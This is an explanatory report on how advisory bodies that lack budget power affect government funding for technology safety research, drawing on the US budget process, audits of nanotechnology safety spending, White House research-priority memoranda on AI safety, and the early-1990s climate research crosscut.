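# Advisory bodies without budget power and their effect on funding for technology safety research

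## How public research money is decided and where advisers fit in

Governments pay for much of the research on new technologies, and most of them also appoint people to advise on which of a technology's risks deserve study. The advisers may be a panel of professors who meet a few times a year, a small office near the head of government, or a laboratory with its own testing staff. These advisory bodies recommend or coordinate, but they cannot allocate other bodies' money because they lack budget authority, the legal power to commit public funds. Presidents, ministers and legislators keep that power, and they have set up advisory bodies without it for nanotechnology, cybersecurity, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence. Some of these bodies have still moved money toward safety research, and their success depended a good deal on who heard the advice and at what time of year.

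### From agency request to grant

The American fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026. Agencies start work on a year's budget about eighteen months before that year begins. At the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, for example, managers draft a request. The Commerce Department adjusts it to fit the secretary's priorities and sends it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that assembles the president's budget. OMB's examiners cut and add, the agencies appeal, and the president and the OMB director settle what remains. The president then sends the resulting request to Congress, which may ignore it.

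Congress uses two kinds of law to decide research funding. An authorization sets up a programme and suggests a spending level but provides no money. An appropriation provides the money. The amounts can differ widely. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress authorized $18.9 billion for fiscal 2027 for the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research outside medicine. According to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing, the administration asked for about $4.0 billion, and the foundation's appropriation for 2026 was $8.75 billion. Advisers who get their recommendation into an authorization have therefore secured a suggested spending level but no money.

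Appropriators can steer money through set-asides, which are amounts the law reserves for one purpose, or through report language, which is instructions in the statement that accompanies the bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) draft of the fiscal 2027 bill covering Commerce and the science agencies includes a set-aside. It would give the International Trade Administration $590 million, of which "not less than" $16.4 million must go to enforcing trade duties against China. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* uses report language to direct government auditors to keep reviewing large NASA projects and to report twice a year. Most direction to NSF about particular programmes also comes through report language. Such language normally lacks the force of law, but agencies mostly comply because the same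 committee writes next year's bill. It is also far easier to get a sentence into a committee's statement than a line into a statute.

After the president signs the appropriations bill, each agency writes a spending plan that divides its lump sums among programmes. These sums can be very large (NSF's main research account held about $7.2 billion in fiscal 2026), so agencies make many of the funding decisions in these plans, and later when programme staff pick projects.

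### Three budgets open at once

These steps overlap. In *NIST Budget Update* (June 16, 2026), Gates and Szakal, who run NIST's budget office and its policy and planning office, reported that officials were working on three fiscal years at once. The same piece of advice would have had a different use in each.

| Fiscal year | Position in mid-June 2026 | What advice could still change |
|---|---|---|
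| 2026 (from October 2025) | Appropriation in law; NIST's spending plan under review in the executive branch | The split within sums that Congress had already fixed |
| 2027 (from October 2026) | President's request before Congress; House and Senate committees at work on their bills | A line in a bill, or a sentence of report language |
| 2028 (from October 2027) | Administration preparing its request | Whether a new programme appears in the request at all |

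The 2026 row shows how late the funding process can run. President Trump signed that year's science appropriation on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year it funded (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026). In mid-June, with three and a half months of the fiscal year left, NIST was still waiting for clearance of its spending plan.

For 2027, the president proposed $729.2 million for NIST's laboratories, down from $843.9 million, and the House version was slightly lower still, at $725.4 million. The president also proposed abolishing a $175 million programme that supports advice centres for small manufacturers around the country, but the House restored all of its funding, probably because the centres have local constituencies, which metrology lacks. This suggests that advisers cannot count on Congress to restore research funding that OMB has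 cut.

NIST's appropriation rose from $1,157 million in fiscal 2025 to $1,847 million in fiscal 2026, but its laboratories got less than the year before. More than a third of the 2026 total, $663 million, was money that members of Congress had directed to particular outside projects.

As usual, Congress then did not finish its appropriations bills before the new fiscal year, 2027, began. Smith (2026) reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* that Congress cleared a stopgap on September 1 to keep agencies running until December 11, having finished none of the year's twelve appropriations bills. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the science bill on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year. Under a stopgap, agencies continue at roughly the previous year's level and generally cannot start anything new, so a recommendation that needs a new budget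 line usually has to wait.

For fiscal 2028, the window for influencing agencies' budget requests was the summer and early autumn of 2026. Each year OMB and the White House science office send agencies a joint memorandum on research priorities. The fiscal 2028 memorandum, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), came out on July 21. The previous year's did not come out until September 23, whereas earlier administrations had usually issued theirs in August, when agencies draft their requests, according to *White House Issues FY27 Science and Technology Priorities* (2025) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies. On September 21, 2026, the Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which represents university, industry and laboratory scientists, wrote to ask the energy secretary and the heads of OMB and the science office to request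 at least $10 billion for the Energy Department's research arm in 2028.

A committee that publishes its report in December 2026 has probably missed the budget request for fiscal 2028, though it can still make its case to Congress for that year. The first budget it can try to influence from the start is fiscal 2029, and that money becomes available in October 2028 at the earliest, twenty-two months after the report.

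In Britain, fewer bodies decide research funding, and they decide it less often. The Treasury sets each department's budget in a spending review every few years. The June 2025 review fixed capital budgets, which include most research spending, up to 2029–30. The science department divides its budget between its own programmes and UK Research and Innovation, which oversees the research councils. The councils award grants based on the judgement of other researchers. Parliament votes on the totals but almost never changes them, so British advisers have no appropriations committee to appeal to when the Treasury turns them down. They have to persuade a minister or an official before the budget is set, or a research council to shift money within its share.

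### Committees, offices and institutes

Advisory bodies come in three kinds. An advisory committee is a panel, mostly of outside experts, that makes recommendations the government is free to ignore. A coordinating office is a small office that aligns the plans of agencies that keep their own budgets. A technical institute has its own staff to test and research a technology. In artificial intelligence, the current examples of technical institutes are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, and Britain's AI Security Institute.

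The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the "science office" of the joint memorandum, is the coordinating office at the top of the American system. Congress created it in 1976, after President Nixon had abolished the previous arrangement for science advice. OSTP staff do much of their coordinating through the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which President Clinton set up by executive order in 1993. The NSTC is formally a cabinet-level body chaired by the president. However, Blevins (2023) writes in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, a study for Congress's research service, that it rarely meets with the president or cabinet members present, and that OSTP staff and agency officials do the work in subcommittees.

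The matching advisory committee is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which dates from an executive order of 1990. Every president since has chosen to re-establish it. President Trump signed the current order, the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, on January 23, 2025. The order allows at most 24 members, who serve unpaid, and the Energy Department covers the council's costs. The council lapses after two years unless the president extends it. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the president named the first 13 members only on March 25, 2026, with ten months of the council's term left, and that almost all of them were current or former chief executives of technology companies. The 2027 budget request went to Congress in April, too soon for the new members to have had any part in it.

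OSTP enters the budget process at four points, according to Blevins. First, it gathers agencies' views on priorities and writes the joint memorandum with OMB. Second, it advises agencies while they draft their budgets. Third, it helps OMB review the drafts, attends when the examiners present them to the OMB director, and gives agencies feedback as they negotiate. Last, it advises on the final decisions, which the president, the OMB director and the cabinet make. But OSTP does not review an agency's proposed budget until the agency has sent it to OMB, and by then the agency has made its main trade-offs. A small safety programme that lost out inside the agency may never appear in anything OSTP reads.

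### What it means to "have a budget"

An advisory body can have a budget in three senses. It may have money for its own staff and running costs, which is what OSTP's appropriation covers. It may also have money to give out as grants. The UK AI Security Institute runs a grant fund, so it can fund safety research at universities without first persuading another budget holder. In the rarest sense, it has a say over other bodies' money. The director of the White House Office of National Drug Control Policy, for example, can declare an agency's draft budget inadequate for the national drug strategy, a power called budget certification.

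Confusing a body's own budget with its influence over other agencies' budgets leads people to overestimate some bodies and underestimate others. If Congress doubled OSTP's appropriation, the office could hire more analysts, but NSF's spending would not change. A body with almost no money of its own could matter a great deal if it influenced how another agency's money was spent.

OSTP received $7.965 million for fiscal 2026, with an estimated 33 posts, and the administration requested the same amount for 2027. The same appropriations act gave NSF and NIST about $10.6 billion between them, roughly 1,300 times as much, and those are only two of the agencies whose research OSTP helps to coordinate. OSTP has more staff than its 33 posts suggest, because agencies lend it people and outside organisations pay for fellows. In October 2022 it listed 136 people, when its budget supported between 33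 and 46. A president who takes little interest in science can shrink this staff by not asking agencies to lend people, and Congress can shrink it by cutting OSTP's appropriation, as it did by about a third in fiscal 2012.

The NSTC has no appropriation. Participating agencies fund it, and their contributions rose from about $12 million in fiscal 2010 to $18 million in 2018. Part of this money pays for permanent offices that coordinate particular fields, and each agency's share depends on how much research it does in the field. In fiscal 2020 the nanotechnology office ran on $2.9 million and the office for computing and networks on $4.4 million. Because the agencies pay the salaries of the people who are supposed to coordinate them, these offices seem unlikely to say publicly that their largest contributor underspends on safety.

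### What the law lets a committee do

Committees that bring in outsiders fall under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), the government may use them "solely for advisory functions", and only the president or a federal officer may decide what to do, unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise. Congress could therefore give a committee a binding role in a spending decision, but it has seldom wanted to.

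Within the rule, a committee has considerable freedom to criticize the government. Its meetings, working papers and minutes are open to the public, and anyone may file a statement. Nothing in the Act stops it from concluding that the president's budget neglects a risk. The controls are procedural. No committee may meet before the government has filed a charter for it, or without a designated federal official present, who can adjourn the meeting. Except for committees that advise the president, that official also approves the agenda. Most committees expire after two years unless renewed. A badly timed report cannot affect funding until twenty-two months later, so a committee can easily be gone before anyone could know whether its advice worked.

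The Act also creates a limited duty to reply. When a presidential committee submits a public report, the president or a delegate must within a year send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. The Act requires no such reply to committees that advise an agency.

Rules dating from December 2025 have made it a little harder for a federal agency to create an advisory committee at its own discretion. Under the eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), the agency must show in writing that the committee is essential and that nobody else in government can supply the advice. It must also state the dollar value of any grants it expects the committee to recommend. Some committees therefore advise directly on grants, but an official still signs the award.

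The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not cover groups made up entirely of federal employees, so it does not require the National Science and Technology Council or its subcommittees to have charters or publish minutes. This probably helps agency officials bargain frankly, but it makes it much harder for anyone else to find out later whether the bargaining changed any funding.

### What counts as safety research

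Safety research is research whose main purpose is to understand or reduce harm from a technology, as opposed to research that uses or advances it. The main purpose can be hard to identify because the same experiment can serve both. A toxicologist who measures how nanoparticles cross the lung wall produces a warning for factory workers and a useful result for a company that designs inhaled drugs. Engineers who train a chatbot to follow instructions reliably make it less dangerous and easier to sell.

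A strict count of safety research includes only work that nobody would have paid for except to reduce harm. This avoids inflating the figure but leaves out a lot of research that does make people safer. A broad count includes anything that reduces harm, whatever the motive, so an agency can report a large safety budget without anyone having done anything new. Agencies benefit from the broad count when advisers or legislators press them to spend more on safety, while their critics benefit from the strict one.

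Politics also affects what counts as safety research. When NIST asked for more money for its AI centre for fiscal 2027, Gates and Szakal listed testing for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats, which most people would call safety work, under the same increase as a plan to "accelerate AI innovation" and American dominance of the market. The budget line does not show how much of that increase is for safety research, so finding out would require looking at what the centre's staff do with the money.

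## How to tell whether an advisory body changed spending

An advisory body that claims credit for a rise in safety spending has to show that the rise was real and would not have happened without the advice. The second point is harder to show because nobody can rerun the same budget without the advisers. Six checks, done in order, can largely settle whether the advice caused the rise.

US funding for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at about 1 to 100 nanometres, is a good case to practise on. Since 2001, the National Nanotechnology Initiative has coordinated research across federal agencies that keep their own budgets. It publishes a crosscut, a table that adds up what several agencies spend on one subject, with a figure for research on health, safety and environmental risks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the projects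 counted in that figure for fiscal 2006 and again for fiscal 2010.

### Fix the spending level before the advice

The baseline is what agencies spent in the last year or two before the advice, counted by the same definition as in later years. The best evidence is a published spending series that began before the advisory body existed. People often use the first figure the body itself collected, but that figure already includes any effect the body had in its early years.

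The National Nanotechnology Initiative set up a working group of agency officials on health and environmental risks in 2003, but agencies did not report safety research separately until fiscal 2005, so their spending before the group existed is unknown. According to GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008), agencies expected to spend about $59 million on safety research in fiscal 2008, 68% more than in 2005, which puts the 2005 figure at about $35 million. For 2006 the government reported $37.7 million, about 3% of the $1.3 billion spent on all nanotechnology research. The 2006 figure is the earliest that GAO audited, so it has to serve as the baseline.

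### Find the recommendation and its date

A recommendation can be tested only if it is specific enough that an agency could fail to follow it, for example by naming a sum, an agency and a year. Any increase would satisfy "spend more on safety". The publication date shows which budgets the advice came too late to shape. The date is less reliable for coordinating offices than for committees of outsiders, because the officials who write a joint plan come from the agencies that will carry it out and know its contents long before it is published.

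The nanotechnology working group published a list of 75 unranked research needs in September 2006, cut it to 25 in August 2007 and issued a strategy in February 2008. By then fiscal 2008 was four months old and agencies expected to spend $59 million that year. So they had planned about $21 million of the rise since 2006 before the strategy came out. Fiscal 2010 was the first budget they could draft using the strategy from the start.

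GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) found that the documents for the successor strategy, from 2011, also did not adequately estimate what the research would cost, and recommended that OSTP have the agencies estimate this cost. In June 2016 an official of the initiative told GAO that no such estimates existed beyond the yearly breakdown of spending by agency. An evaluator can therefore check whether agencies spent more, but not whether they spent what the working group thought necessary.

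### Follow it through request, appropriation and actual spending

A programme can be cut or eliminated at any stage between the president's request and the agency's spending plan. Its obligations, the sums the agency has committed through grants and contracts, show whether its funding changed. Agency totals are too broad to show changes in a single programme. Sykes, testifying to the House Science Committee about NASA's planetary research, asked for budgets by programme element, "with all assumptions and adjustments explained".

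Spending figures can be hard to get. NASA Watch's *An Investigative Report on the Funding of NASA Planetary Research and Analysis* (2026) describes a study of fiscal 2011 to 2025 that drew partly on documents obtained under freedom-of-information law. The study concluded that NASA had failed to expand this research as the National Academies, a nonprofit institution that gives scientific advice, had recommended for decades. It also concluded that NASA had failed to carry out directives from Congress on the same subject. Advisers who win a directive from Congress therefore still have to check what the agency spent.

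The nanotechnology crosscut reported "actual agency investments", but officials disagreed about what that meant. OMB told GAO that agencies reported the sums the law allowed them to commit, while agency officials generally said they had reported obligations, the sums they had committed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported obligations for 2009 and the sums it was allowed to commit for 2010. NIST entered $43.4 million of economic-stimulus money for nanotechnology under 2009, but committed only $6 million of it that year and the rest the next. In February 2012 the initiative's website still showed the original estimate. Errors like these mostly shift money between neighbouring years, so they could ruin a comparison of 2009 with 2010 but matter less over four years.

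### Check for relabelling

An agency can raise its safety figure by relabelling existing work as safety research. OMB's analysts looked only at totals, which cannot reveal this. Detecting it requires getting the list of projects and checking the main purpose of each one. For 2006, GAO's staff judged projects from abstracts and grant applications, discussed the doubtful ones with agency officials, and changed their judgment where the officials made a good case.

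They concluded that 22 of the 119 projects, which accounted for $6.5 million of the $37.0 million they examined, were not mainly about safety. Twenty of the 22 belonged to NSF. Many used nanotechnology to filter water or clean up polluted soil and did not investigate whether nanomaterials are dangerous. The initiative had a category for environmental improvement until 2004 but dropped it when it adopted new categories in fiscal 2005. Programme managers then put such projects under safety because no other category fitted better.

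For 2010 the government reported $90.2 million, about 5% of $1.9 billion. GAO could not clearly establish a safety purpose for 43 of the 236 projects it reviewed, or 18%. Those 43 projects had $15.5 million of $91.4 million, or 17%, so the doubtful share is nearly the same whether measured by projects or by money. The correction below applies each year's doubtful share of the money to the total the government reported. It assumes that the few agencies GAO did not audit, which accounted for 4% of the money in 2006 and 7% in 2010, made errors at the same rate.

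| | Fiscal 2006 | Fiscal 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported safety research | $37.7 million | $90.2 million |
| Doubtful share of audited money | 18% | 17% |
| Corrected safety research | $31 million | $75 million |
| Corrected, in 2010 dollars | $35 million | $75 million |
| Corrected share of all nanotechnology research | 2.4% | 3.9% |

The correction lowers safety spending by about a sixth in both years, but spending still grew by a factor of 2.4, or about 2.1 after inflation. If agencies mislabel the same share of the money every year, the total is too high but the trend is right. GAO's test was probably stricter in 2010, when it also excluded projects whose purpose was unclear, so the corrected figures may slightly understate the growth.

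A stricter comparison leaves out the FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, because the 2006 crosscut did not include them. It also removes from the 2010 projects that GAO reviewed about $8 million of one-off stimulus money at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research. Funding for projects that passed GAO's test at the same five agencies still rose by about four-fifths, from $35 million in 2006 (in 2010 dollars) to roughly $64 million in 2010.

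The growth was uneven across agencies. Safety research that passed the test went from $3.6 million to $16.9 million at the Environmental Protection Agency and from $5.6 million to $26.4 million, stimulus included, at NIH. At NSF it went from $14.7 million to $17.1 million, barely more than inflation. NSF had reported a rise of $6 million, but $3.6 million of that was for doubtful projects. NSF officials told GAO that they counted a project if it had some relevance to safety. The crosscut therefore greatly overstated NSF's growth, although the government-wide trend it showed was about right.

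The crosscut also left out some safety research. Between 2004 and 2007 the FDA used operating funds for 15 projects on the health risks of nanomaterials, including one on whether titanium dioxide particles in sunscreen pass through the skin. NIH's work on nanotechnology for drug delivery also produced information on toxicity, but NIH reported that work elsewhere because its main purpose was medical. In *Nanotechnology*, GAO's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Robinson (2008) explained that the auditors could not total this research because the agencies did not systematically track it. The true 2006 level was therefore higher than $31 million by an unknown amount. Some of the later growth may be existing work that agencies had begun to count, as the FDA did from 2009.

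GAO's 2008 audit recommended that OSTP give agencies better guidance on what to report as safety research. John Marburger, OSTP's director, replied that the crosscut was "open to reasonable, different interpretations" and that agencies already had extensive guidance. He did not believe more guidance would improve coordination, though he agreed to discuss it with the agencies. GAO later found that OSTP had issued no new guidance and closed the recommendation as not implemented. Officials can coordinate research well with approximate figures, so Marburger had a point, but an outsider needs accurate figures to tell whether the coordination worked. OSTP was in the best position to supply them, although its own work was in question.

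### Ask what would have happened without the body

A rising total budget is the easiest rival explanation to test. Overall spending on nanotechnology research grew from $1.3 billion to $1.9 billion. If safety had kept its corrected 2.4% share, its funding would have reached about $45 million by 2010. Actual safety funding was roughly $30 million higher, which reflects a shift toward safety.

The working group may have contributed to that shift. Officials at every agency GAO interviewed in 2008 were satisfied with it, and several credited it with joint projects. But the initiative had begun reporting safety separately because concern about the risks was already growing, and that concern could also have changed the agencies' budgets. Much of the growth came from health and environmental agencies, which had their own reasons to study toxicity.

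One way to separate these explanations is to check whether agencies moved money toward the topics the group ranked highest. GAO sorted the 2006 projects by the ranking the group published in 2007. Excluding human health, where all needs ranked equally, 43% of projects addressed the top two needs in their field and 37% addressed the bottom two. These figures are a good baseline because agencies chose the projects before the ranking existed. A clear shift toward the top-ranked needs by 2010 would have been evidence of influence, but GAO's second audit sorted projects by the material studied instead of by the ranking.

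A crisis can lead a government both to create an advisory body and to spend more. *What Makes Commissions Successful* (Tama and Kirchhoff, 2019) draws on Tama's study of all 55 American national security commissions created between 1981 and 2009. Tama checked whether the government adopted each commission's most prominent recommendations within two years. Commissions that followed a crisis had 56% of these recommendations fully adopted and another 15% partly adopted, compared with 31% and 17% for the rest. Legislators are more likely to act after a disaster whether or not a commission tells them to, so this difference doesn't by itself show that commissions are more persuasive then.

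A minister may also have wanted the spending before an advisory body recommended it. Tama (2012), in *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, expected commissions to have more effect when the executive branch created them. If they do, the reason may be that presidents appoint panels to recommend what they already favour. The best evidence against this explanation is a record showing that the minister or agency had different plans before the advice, such as a draft budget or an earlier refusal.

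### Check whether the money lasted

A stimulus law or a sympathetic committee chairman can raise funding for a single year. Evidence of a lasting increase has to come from several further years of obligations, measured under the same definition and excluding one-off money. Evaluators make mistakes when they stop at the peak year or count a multi-year grant as new money each time a payment falls due. GAO checked nanotechnology funding at the project level only for 2006 and 2010, so its checks cannot show whether the corrected level held afterwards.

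### Why neither accepted recommendations nor dollars are enough

Advisory bodies like to count accepted recommendations, but they can raise the count by recommending what agencies already intend to do. An agency may also accept a recommendation and do nothing about it. OSTP "generally concurred" with GAO's findings in 2008 and then issued no guidance. Agencies can carry out most of what advisers recommend without getting the expected money. SpaceNews reported that a National Academies committee found NASA and other agencies had generally done a good job of implementing a 2013 survey of priorities in solar and space physics, although funding had been lower than predicted in the survey.

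Spending totals are harder to fake, but whether they show that advice worked depends on what they are compared with. Kiraly and Dreier (2024) compared NASA's proposed budgets with a survey of planetary science whose cheaper programme would cost $35 billion over ten years. NASA had spent about $25.3 billion, in 2024 dollars, over the previous ten. If it spent $30 billion over the next ten, the survey could be credited with a rise of nearly a fifth or judged to have fallen a seventh short. Spending totals also don't show whether advice redirected a fixed budget toward better projects, which may be the most that a small advisory body can hope for.

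Few studies have tried to measure how science advice affects budgets. About once a decade, American astronomers publish a survey ranking the facilities they want the government to fund. In *An Overview of Seven Astronomical Decadal Surveys*, Pan and Trimble (2023) checked what became of these requests. Of 129 requests in the first six surveys, 45 were in operation within fifteen years on mostly federal money, and 38 never happened or probably never will. Others came late or with mostly state, private or foreign money. Pan and Trimble acknowledge that they have no "placebo control", since nobody knows what the government would have built without the surveys. Some important projects, such as the COBE satellite, went ahead although no survey had quite ranked them.

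The best-designed comparison is *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, in which Hegde and Sampat examined lobbying by patients' groups and NIH funding for 955 rare diseases between 1998 and 2008. They could compare diseases that had active lobbies with diseases that did not. Lobbying was associated with more mentions of a disease in the report language of appropriations bills, and NIH appeared to respond by inviting research proposals on the diseases mentioned. NYU Stern, Hegde's business school, put the overall effect at 3 to 15% of NIH's new spending on rare diseases. The design cannot fully rule out other causes, because lobbying worked best when the science had just advanced or deaths had risen, and either could attract money by itself. Patients' groups can also press Congress for years in a way that a government advisory committee usually cannot, so the estimate is a poor guide to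 what advisers could achieve.

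## Getting a priority into the president's budget guidance: White House science councils

Patients' groups lobby Congress, but a body inside the executive branch can act earlier, by getting its subject into the president's request before Congress sees it. OSTP and OMB send research agencies an annual memorandum on research priorities at about the time the agencies prepare that request, so advisers have an obvious reason to want a line in it. The White House can easily grant one, though, so the test of its effect is whether agencies then ask for the money.

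### How the memorandum works

While OSTP gathers views for the memorandum, officials from agencies that share a subject meet in working groups to divide up the work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The President's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2014). Agencies supply much of the memorandum's material, so a priority in it may be something they already meant to fund. Advisers who want to add a subject have to reach those working groups months before publication. In 2026 they could also try to get it into a longer OSTP report, whose recommendations agencies were to carry out. The White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes the memorandum as an annex to that report.

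An agency that ignores the memorandum breaks no rule. Kratsios and Vought asked agencies to account for the fiscal 2028 guidance "as appropriate", and the OSTP director has no direct authority over any of them. Ignoring it is still risky, because OSTP staff later help OMB's examiners check whether a request reflects the president's priorities. An examiner looking for savings has a reason to start with programmes that the memorandum leaves out, and an agency appealing a cut has a better argument if the programme is among the listed priorities. OSTP therefore relies on OMB's power, and the memorandum's influence depends on how much weight the examiners give it.

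The fiscal 2028 memorandum is somewhat more demanding than that wording suggests. Agencies must classify their research by type, name the programmes through which they will shift toward early-stage work, and justify any large expansion of later-stage development. Those with at least $3 billion in research funds also had to send an action plan by October 19, 2026. But the plans cover how agencies run research, such as longer grants and more prizes, and Kratsios and Vought excluded budget choices from them. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST and its AI centre, probably doesn't have to write a plan, because its research budget was about $2 billion in fiscal 2023, according to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Quadrennial Science and Technology Review Report* (2024).

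### AI safety in the last two memoranda

In its fiscal 2027 memorandum, the White House (2025) asked agencies to emphasize several subjects that most people would count as AI safety research, including interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and adversarial robustness (withstanding deliberate attempts to make a system fail). Ten months later, its guidance no longer included these subjects.

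| Subject | Fiscal 2027 (September 2025) | Fiscal 2028 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Interpretability, controllability, steerability, robustness, better evaluation | No entry |
| AI as a research tool | One of several applied priorities | The central AI priority |
| Cybersecurity | Resilience, including post-quantum cryptography | Post-quantum cryptography, as a branch of mathematics |
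| Biosecurity | Detecting threats; screening genetic sequences and other products for danger | No entry |

The AI priority for fiscal 2028 is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Kratsios and Vought said the mission avoids "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant". That is a reasonable argument against paying universities to build bigger chatbots, but a weaker one against funding safety research, since companies have less reason to pay for findings that would mostly benefit their competitors or the public.

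Despite the omission, an NSF official can still propose an interpretability programme for 2028, but can no longer cite a line in the memorandum that supports it. The best remaining argument is probably the memorandum's general instruction, from Kratsios and Vought, to favour AI work that "industry is unlikely to pursue on its own". They also asked agencies to map which technical problems their grants neglect, and an advisory body could offer to do this for AI safety.

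### Did agencies ask for the money?

Agencies send their drafts to OMB in confidence, so outsiders can compare the memorandum only with the president's final request. For fiscal 2027 the comparison is discouraging, because the administration proposed to cut NSF, the natural funder of university research on interpretability, by more than half. A subject could gain a larger share of NSF's budget and still lose money. NIST did ask for more for its AI centre, but the administration had backed the centre in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, two months before the memorandum. According to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Presidents FY 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the administration also sought $16 million less for the Agriculture Department's main competitive research programme, leaving it $419 million, although the memorandum had listed plant health, animal disease and food safety as priorities.

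These are only three budgets, and the fiscal 2027 memorandum came out too late to shape most of the drafting. Timing is a weaker excuse in an older case. *Move money to high-end computing, connectivity, administration says* (Nextgov, 2004) reports that on August 12, 2004, OSTP and OMB told agencies to move money from lower priorities into supercomputing and "cyber infrastructure" for fiscal 2006. Six months later, the federal computing research programme's fiscal 2006 crosscut (NITRD, 2005) put NASA's contribution at $74.3 million, down from $162.9 million. NASA had moved money from research on intelligent systems and on linking computers into grids to returning the space shuttle to flight and President Bush's plans for space exploration. Part of the drop was only a change in what NASA counted, but NASA had still favoured projects the president wanted more over a priority in the memorandum.

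Congress might not fund the memorandum's priorities even when budget requests follow them. OSTP's 2024 review, which took its themes from the Biden administration's memoranda, noted that President Biden had proposed the largest research budgets ever, but acknowledged that spending caps had limited what Congress provided for fiscal 2024.

### The joint budgets of the early 1990s

The White House had more success when OMB helped to plan the research as well as signing the guidance, as it did under D. Allan Bromley, a physicist and President George H. W. Bush's science adviser from 1989 to 1993. Bromley ran the Federal Coordinating Council for Science, Engineering, and Technology, the predecessor of the NSTC. Its committees assembled crosscuts, in which agencies planned research on a subject together before the president's budget came out. The best-documented crosscut is the US Global Change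 Research Program, which covers climate and other changes to the planet. It is a fair analogue for safety research because its top priority in fiscal 1992 was to find out whether human activities were changing the climate.

The climate effort began badly. According to *This far and no further*, a history of the committee behind it, OSTP's director set the committee up in 1987 because OSTP and OMB thought agencies were planning their work poorly. At the first meeting, the agencies refused to accept the chairman, and OMB told them bluntly not to expect new money. The chairman soon left the committee and the government.

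The committee started again under a new chairman and had a working method by the early 1990s. *Our Changing Planet*, the Committee on Earth and Environmental Sciences' plan for fiscal 1992, sets out a framework that ranked seven fields of science. Members judged each proposed project on its relevance, scientific merit, cost and how soon it would produce results, among other criteria. They preferred strengthening existing programmes to starting new ones. Agencies also had to approve the inclusion of their own projects, so the committee could not commit their money without their consent. The finished plan went to Congress as a supplement to the president's budget and listed what each agency would spend.

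OMB agreed to take part in the committee. Robert Grady, one of its senior officials, was a member, so agencies could learn early what the budget office would accept. The directors of OMB and OSTP also issued joint "Terms of Reference" several months before each budget round, which set out what the agencies, the committee and the White House offices each had to do, according to the National Research Council's *Advancing the Science of Climate Change* (2010). Once the committee issued its plan, the whole administration backed it. OMB got a clearer view of a fast-growing area of spending, and agencies had a better chance of an increase than if they had asked separately.

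Congress put much of this into law in 1990. Under 15 U.S.C. § 2935, agencies must itemize their climate research in their budget requests, and the president must let the committee comment on their estimates. The law does not require OMB to protect any amount.

Agencies counted $659 million of climate research in fiscal 1990, and the president asked for $1,034 million for 1991. In Pennisi's *Billion-Dollar Budget For Global Change Means Big Boosts For NASA, NOAA, NSF*, the committee's vice-chairman, Robert Corell, conceded that the 1990 total had swelled when agencies redefined existing work as climate research, but said that the $375 million increase for 1991 was new money. He had an interest in saying so, but the later plan largely supports him. It implies that agencies received about $954 million in 1991, or nearly four-fifths of the requested increase. The president then asked for another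 24%, to $1,186 million, for 1992. Because of the relabelling, the 1990 total is useless as evidence of growth up to that year, but it is a decent baseline for the next two.

The longer funding record is less impressive. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025) shows the total, in 2023 dollars, rising from $1.0 billion in 1990 to $2.3 billion in 2000, but only to $2.7 billion by 2020. The total jumped by more than a third in 2021, but NSF's figure rose from $267 million to $709 million that year, which looks much more like a change in counting than a change in research. The National Research Council's history instead shows spending falling from $2.2 billion in 1990 to $1.8 billion in 2008, in 2008 dollars. Its 1990 figure is probably wrong, since it is hard to reconcile with the $659 million that agencies reported at the time.

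High-performance computing went through the same process. OSTP proposed $638 million for fiscal 1992, up 30% from $489 million, and the following year's plan reported actual 1992 funding of about $655 million. Little of this was safety research, and the method seems to have worked for whatever subject the White House picked.

The committee probably made the increase in climate research funding larger and better organized, but the increase already had political support. Climate was already high on the political agenda, and each side had its own reason to pay for research. Roger Pielke Jr., who wrote his doctoral thesis on the 1990 law, lists these reasons in The Honest Broker's *Trump Comes for Climate Research* (2025). Scientists wanted funding, Democrats hoped the findings would lead to action on climate, and Republicans saw research as a substitute for action. Pielke and a colleague later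 concluded that the scientists and the Republicans who wanted to avoid new energy policies had benefited most. NASA also had satellites to build, and was due to receive nearly half of the increase sought for 1991.

The Republican motive is relevant to advisers on other technologies. Money for safety research can be easiest to get when legislators would rather not regulate, but the research may then become a reason to delay regulation.

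The practice faded partly because Bromley left with President Bush in January 1993 and President Clinton replaced the council with the NSTC that November. Money had already become tighter. In Mervis's *Science Budget*, Bromley tells scientists that the budget is now a question of priorities, and the climate committee's plan for 1992 cited "overall constraints" on federal funding as its reason for narrowing the programme. When budgets are flat, a joint plan has to take money from someone, so agencies have less reason to join. The committee could not make them join, and the National Academies later recorded the criticism that the programme had no authority to redirect agencies' long-standing work.

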